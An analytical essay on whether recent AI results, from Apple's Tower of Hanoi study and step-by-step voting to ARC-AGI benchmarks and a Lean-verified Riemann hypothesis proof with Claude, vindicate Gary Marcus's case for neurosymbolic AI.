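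Lawsen was right about River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The Apple team had counted every attempt at those puzzles as a failure. They left the puzzles out of the revised paper and noted that the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards. Marcus later dismissed Lawsen's comment as an error-ridden joke generated by AI. It did contain errors, some of which Lawsen corrected, but the unsolvable puzzles were a real mistake in Apple's study, though one that doesn't affect the Hanoi results.

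Other critics objected to the ban on tools. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argue that the collapse reflects the test conditions rather than a limit of reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, argues that failing to list every move should not be treated as an inability to reason. In a small trial, Lawsen asked four models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, and they nearly always wrote a correct one.

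Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs probably appear in the training data, so writing one is little evidence that a model understands the puzzle. They compare the critics to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. This is a fair defence of their test as a measure of what a model can do unaided. But the trial is still evidence against the idea that the models had only a solution for small cases, because the program the models wrote works for any number of discs.

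### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, a team led by researchers at the company Cognizant solved the 20-disc puzzle with a small language model and no code interpreter. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) called gpt-4.1-mini, which does not write long reasoning, separately for each move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, and the software passed both to the next call.

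For every move, the software collected several answers as votes and accepted one once it was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were more often wrong. The software made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The arithmetic shows why such a small lead is enough. Suppose the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one. The chance that the correct answer is the first to get k votes ahead is

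1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and a lead of three, the vote fails about once in a billion moves, so the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. A lead of two would reduce that to about 35%. Without voting, the chance of a perfect run would be less than one in 10^455, and drawing 1,024 complete solutions in the manner of o3 would be useless. Extra test-time compute can therefore help a great deal when used to check single steps, even where repeating the whole attempt achieves nothing. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

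This works only if the correct answer is the most likely one at every step and the errors are largely independent. Both conditions held here, though one move took 18 rounds of voting. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the researchers added discs. That fits the idea that Apple's models lost track of the position, since each call in this system received the current position.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a plan from coming up with one, which they call insight, and they tested only execution. They supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. Language models suggest that strategy more often than any other, but the puzzle is famous, so they may have learned it from their training data. The result is strong evidence that a language model can apply a known rule over a very long series of steps, given suitable software around it. It does not show that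 a model can find the rule for an unfamiliar problem, which is the ability Marcus doubts most.

### Marcus's claim of vindication

A month after the Apple paper appeared, Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had improved their models by adding the symbolic methods that leading neural network researchers had rejected. He noted that the models Apple tested had failed without code, and that models that could call Python did much better. In his informal trials, ChatGPT without code filled a crossword grid with non-words such as "RCRCT", while o3 built correct grids by writing a program.

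Marcus's main evidence was a graph from the launch of xAI's Grok 4. It showed that on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, additional training compute brought diminishing gains, while tools brought a large one. Because Marcus also counts search as a symbolic technique, o3's ARC result would support neurosymbolic AI even if o3 never ran any code. But this makes it harder for him to argue that o3's search provides no evidence about generalization.

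The graph shows that tools helped on that test. It does not show that they matter more than the network using them, and an experiment on Apple's puzzles suggests that both matter. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, ran two DeepSeek and two Qwen models five times on each puzzle. Without Python, no model solved Hanoi with nine or more discs. With it, all four succeeded every time, up to the maximum of 13. In Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks, the same interpreter let DeepSeek-R1 solve every case, while its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3 solved one in five. (The paper's River Crossing results are doubtful, since they include successes on the puzzles that have no solution.)

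Tools may also weaken models' reasoning. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that access to a code interpreter raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points. But it also found that the models' reasoning became shallower and, with frequent tool use, less coherent, so a correct answer could come with a flawed argument.

Marcus qualified his own claim, writing that attaching an interpreter to a language model is useful but may not lead to AGI, and that o3 made up facts more often than o1 did. Above all, Python runs the code exactly as written, but the code still comes from a system "highly dependent on similarity to training examples". The program may be excellent on familiar problems but buggy or entirely wrong on unfamiliar ones.

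Song and colleagues also tested Checker Jumping, in which the player swaps two rows of coloured checkers by sliding and jumping. With three checkers of each colour, the solution takes 15 moves, compared with 8,191 for Hanoi with 13 discs. All four models failed every time, even with Python. Shojaee and colleagues think that models are less familiar with this puzzle than with Hanoi. Five runs of early-2025 models cannot establish a lasting limit, and Song and colleagues did not let the models reason before writing the code. Still, code helped with Hanoi but not with the more obscure Checker Jumping, even though Checker Jumping needed far fewer moves.

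### What counts as neurosymbolic

Marcus relies on a broad definition of "neurosymbolic". He quotes Chollet as saying that a language model combined with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic by universally accepted definitions. Belle and Marcus later left open whether such a combination qualifies.

An obvious objection is that using such a broad definition concedes the debate. The companies built large language models, the approach Marcus had criticized, and then let them use ordinary software. If that makes a system neurosymbolic, its success may show only that scaled-up networks have become good enough to use tools. The network also does much of what Marcus assigned to symbols. When it writes a recursive Hanoi program, it produces a rule over variables, and the interpreter merely executes it.

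Marcus answers that he had asked for such a combination all along. In his 2018 paper on deep learning, he wrote that the field should keep the method but treat it "not as a universal solvent" but as one tool among many, like a power screwdriver in a box that also holds hammers and pliers. He called for joining networks that classify what they perceive with symbolic systems that handle inference and abstraction. So he did not change his position after the fact, but the division of labour he described differs somewhat from the one in o3, where the network also does the abstraction.

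The vindication claim is most convincing against Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2018, Hinton said that recent progress had come from taking in data, not from "people putting programs inside", and compared hybrid systems to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. A model that calls Python has a program inside in a fairly literal sense, and performs better as a result.

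This evidence does less to answer Richard Sutton's objection to hand-crafted symbolic elements. He has long argued that search and learning, general methods that benefit from more computing power, eventually overtake systems built on human knowledge. Sutton counts search as a general method and Marcus counts it as a symbolic one, so both can claim o3 as support. Sutton objects mainly to rules that people write for one domain, and a Python interpreter contains no knowledge of any particular puzzle, so its success does not contradict him.

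Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, called Marcus's 2018 paper "mostly wrong" when it came out. Marcus complains that LeCun never explained why, and notes that LeCun has since come to agree that language models alone will not lead to AGI. But LeCun favours a different solution from Marcus's, networks that learn models of the world.

In 2026, Marcus extended his claim to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he pointed to leaked source code containing a 3,167-line file of deeply nested if-then rules, and concluded that the agent was neurosymbolic and succeeded because of it. He also called the symbolic code "a mess" and the approach only a starting point. Calling the agent neurosymbolic on this basis stretches the definition further, because nearly all commercial software contains if-then rules. The leak also does not show how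 much the rules contribute to the agent's performance.

### Hanoi with a robot arm

*The Price Is Not Right*, a Tufts University study by Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), compares how a neural network and a hybrid system play Hanoi with blocks, using a simulated robot arm. The network was a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In the hybrid, a symbolic planner worked out the sequence of moves and small neural networks carried them out. The researchers also tested a second version of the vision-language-action model, which they gave the correct plan one step at a time.

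| Task | Network alone | Network given the plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks, not seen in training | 0% | 0% | 78% |

The hybrid trained on 50 demonstrations of simple stacking and none of Hanoi, whereas the networks trained on 300 Hanoi episodes. Training the hybrid took about one-eightieth as much energy.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus took the study as vindication of the Apple paper. He wrote that the networks, like Apple's models, worked fine on small versions and broke down on larger ones. But a 34% success rate on three blocks is not fine, and much of that failure may have little to do with planning. Three blocks take seven moves, and a robot that succeeds at each move 87% of the time will complete all seven about 38% of the time. Duggan and colleagues attribute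 the failures mainly to inaccurate movements, and the network that received a perfect plan did even worse.

The four-block result supports Marcus better. By the same arithmetic, the network should have finished the 15 moves about 12% of the time, but it never did. Both networks seemed to repeat the three-block solution, moving the first block to the right-hand platform when it belonged in the middle. The second network did this even though its instructions gave the correct destination.

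Marcus concedes that the hybrid is purpose-built and says he would like a general system that works out what each situation requires. Language models can already do part of that work. When Duggan and colleagues showed GPT-5 pictures of the start and the goal and explained the rules, it wrote an optimal plan in 84% of cases and an invalid one in the rest.

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches for simulated household tasks. A vision-language model looks for the relevant facts and writes them as a formal planning problem, which a symbolic planner then solves. The system succeeded on 94.5–99.5% of tasks in one simulator and 90.3–97.8% in another. A small model with the planner was more reliable than a much larger model without one, and additional free-form reasoning did not make up the difference. The planner still needs an explicit description of the available actions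 and their effects, which is easier to supply for a simulated kitchen than for a problem nobody has described before.

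## Later ARC tests and machine-checked mathematics

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize announced in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids as the first test. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that its designers removed every puzzle that brute force could solve and that most of the new ones combine two or more rules. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that people can solve all of the new puzzles without prior training.

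The released o3 failed this test almost completely, but later systems improved quickly. In the table below, the figures for 2026 models come from ARC Prize, the Poetiq result comes from IntuitionLabs, and the latest contest result comes from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Released o3 | under 3% |
| November 2025 | Best contest entry | 24% |
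| December 2025 | Poetiq | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Best contest entry | 91.25% |

Poetiq's system was a refinement loop, which proposes an answer, checks it and revises it. Contest entries work under tighter conditions than commercial models. They run offline, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives their budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. o3 had cost $27 per puzzle on the easier test. In the results of 4 December 2026, four teams passed the contest's 85% target, led by Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model. The 2025 winner had spent 20 cents per puzzle, so bigger budgets explain little of the rise in the top score from 24% to 91%.

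Faisal attributes the 2026 gains to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, and some simpler systems show what each can do alone. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It was trained on the puzzles' example pairs, including those from the puzzles it then had to answer. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. In 2026, another network trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Neither started from a language model, so training on web text cannot explain their scores.

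Case and Danger's system, AlexNot, has no neural network. It looks for a program that turns each example input into its output, prefers programs that are short and make few errors, and improves them by evolutionary search. Explicitly coded pattern matchers for basic notions, such as movement and counting, guide the search. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set at $0.000035 per puzzle. When Case and Danger combined it with the neural system that had won in 2025 with 24%, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The 24% and 31.53% scores may come from different sets of puzzles, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

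This modestly supports combining the two approaches. AlexNot is extremely cheap to run, but the best language models score about seven times as high, and Case and Danger themselves say the field should not go back to purely symbolic AI.

### Games with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. At each step the system receives a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of allowed actions. It gets no description of the objects, the rules or the goal, so it has to work these out by acting.

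Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score for each level compares the number of actions a system took with the number people needed when they first met the game. A score of 100% means that the system completed every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline. Blind trial and error therefore scores badly. But the score doesn't count computation between actions, so a model can search for any length of time before it moves without lowering its score.

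The best commercial model scored 0.51% at the launch, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in July. OpenAI thought the low scores were partly due to ARC Prize's harness, the software that manages a model's memory and repeated calls. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its moves and some short notes, and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens.

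ARC Prize has since tested models with two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games, and Faisal and ARC Prize's results table supply the others:

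| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's table does not name the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably the adapter.)

Both the harness and the model raised GPT-6 Astra's score, although the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits only the harness. The harness added 37 points for GPT-6 Astra, while changing the model from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra added about 55 points on ARC Prize's own harness. The adapter contains no rules about the games. It returns to the model what the model has already worked out, much as Meyerson and colleagues' software supplied the current position of the discs at every move of the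 Tower of Hanoi.

Astra also did better when it reasoned for longer. On the standard harness, it scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The total cost fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because it finished the games in fewer actions. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. If extra test-time compute only produced more guesses, it probably would not reduce the number of moves a model needs in an unfamiliar game.

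### Who writes the symbols

ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models". It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves.

Marcus could take this as confirmation of his view, because written game rules have the operations over variables and the structured representations that he has long called for. On this reading, Astra succeeded because it worked from explicit rules instead of relying on resemblance to earlier cases.

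But nobody built the rules or the notation into Astra. A neural network produced them for games it had not seen, which is hard to reconcile with the view that engineers must add symbolic machinery to get abstraction. The observation therefore supports Marcus's account of what good reasoning requires more than his account of how to build it. However, OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained Astra, so Marcus's 2024 worry about generated training examples could also apply to practice games. The rules a model writes down also may not be the ones that determine its moves, a problem Beger and colleagues faced with o3's stated rules.

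Schema, the harness Zeng and colleagues built, requires the symbolic step. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties to track. It then writes the game's mechanism as a program, and the software checks the program's predictions against the record of the game so far. If a prediction is wrong, the model revises the program. It plans its next moves inside the program before acting. Chollet saw this as the advantage of code over instructions in words.

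With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The same model scored 13.3% on them with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two changes, so executable rules seem to add a lot beyond memory. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached about 99%.

Zeng and colleagues reported these scores themselves, and ARC Prize has not verified them. Their procedure was also generous, because they reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or at a higher setting and kept the better result. The games are public, so a harness may also end up suited to them. Even so, second attempts are unlikely to explain most of the gap between 38% and 95%.

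AlexNot and Schema both test candidate programs by running them, but AlexNot generates the candidates from parts its designers chose, while in Schema a language model proposes them. Their scores don't show which approach is better, because the two systems took different tests. However, experience in the ARC-AGI-3 contest favours leaving more to the model. ARC Prize describes a mid-2026 entry from Tufa Labs, the team that later won the contest with 72.56%. The entry ran an openly available model with 27 billion parameters that wrote its own code, and the team found that hand-made tools made it worse, as Richard Sutton would have predicted. By September, Astra had also passed Schema's scores on unpublished games without being made to write a program for each game.

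### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is close to an ideal case for search because software can check a finished proof exactly. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write theorems and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A sound kernel accepts no incorrect proofs, whereas the judging model in the earlier example accepted about ten wrong answers. The kernel cannot produce a proof, so at least one attempt must still be correct.

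On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large collection of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. Marcus responded the next day in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026). He complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the model's architecture, training data or failure rate. He also objected that it had not said whether it used Lean throughout or only to check the proofs at the end. Marcus treated these omissions as a reason for uncertainty about how far the method generalizes. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or only "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" with no use outside mathematics.

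Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had proposed in 1859. Aaronson (2026) explains the hypothesis in accessible terms in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. It states that the number of primes up to n differs by not much more than √n from the number expected if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. Alpöge released the proof, which also covers a generalized form of the hypothesis, on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean.

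The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it, which rules out a valid proof of the wrong statement. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026) ran another check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

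In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But he argued that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided the work for months. He also said the proof ran to 250,000 pages and, as far as he had heard, introduced no new techniques. Above all, he wrote, it had relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of two million lines that hundreds of people or more had written over several years. He compared the achievement to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, an impressive use of brute force that led to little else.

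Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, partly supports Marcus's point about guidance. Alpöge chose the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and steered the work to the right analogous case. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude made the central suggestion about how long a certain chain of constructions should be. Alpöge therefore contributed a lot, but he did not give Claude the answer to write out. Nobody has reported a comparable attempt without him, so it is unknown whether Claude needed his help.

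The objection about length stopped applying within a week, when Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026). The ideas will take longer to assess. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to explain and reconstruct the argument for themselves. Until then, it is too early to agree with Marcus that the proof contains nothing new, particularly as Alpöge described one of its starting ideas as "new and shocking".

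Marcus has a stronger case about Lean. Aaronson notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate has had to be retracted, while several without one have. So even in mathematics, models still produce convincing but wrong arguments, and it takes a symbolic checker to make their output trustworthy.

The checker is still not the source of the proof. No existing text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone who claims that a language model's proposals stay close to its training data must now allow for a great deal of recombination. Marcus could answer that each step was familiar and that Mathlib supplied many of the parts, but the earlier reply to his argument about search already allows for that.

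### Fields without a proof checker

The Deep Blue comparison is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue only played chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose language model. Claude Fable 5.2 also has the best score on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's team thinks the proof and the games drew on the same abilities of finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. The foundation nevertheless plans a fourth test for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones.

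Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction from AI, drew a much broader conclusion than Marcus. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the development of better AI. Both consider checking important, and they differ mainly over how much can be checked. Marcus means formal verification, which is rare outside mathematics and software. Yudkowsky includes anything with a clear test, such as the games of ARC-AGI-3, where a player can try a move and see what happens. Current methods are therefore not limited to areas where formal proof is possible. But in many of Marcus's examples, from biology, business and robotics, tests are slow, expensive or ambiguous.

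In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard advanced AI as a transformative technology, but they expect the speed of its effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what the models can do. On that view, the effects in medicine or business could come slowly even if the methods behind the proof transfer to those fields.

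Forecasting falls between the two kinds of task. Software can't check a prediction when a model makes it, but the questions eventually have definite answers, so developers can train and test their systems on old ones. The Riemann proof was hard to forecast. Shortly before it appeared, Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%, according to Mowshowitz. Human forecasters on the platform Metaculus missed it too, with an estimate of 2035. One question is little evidence of how well either forecasts in general.
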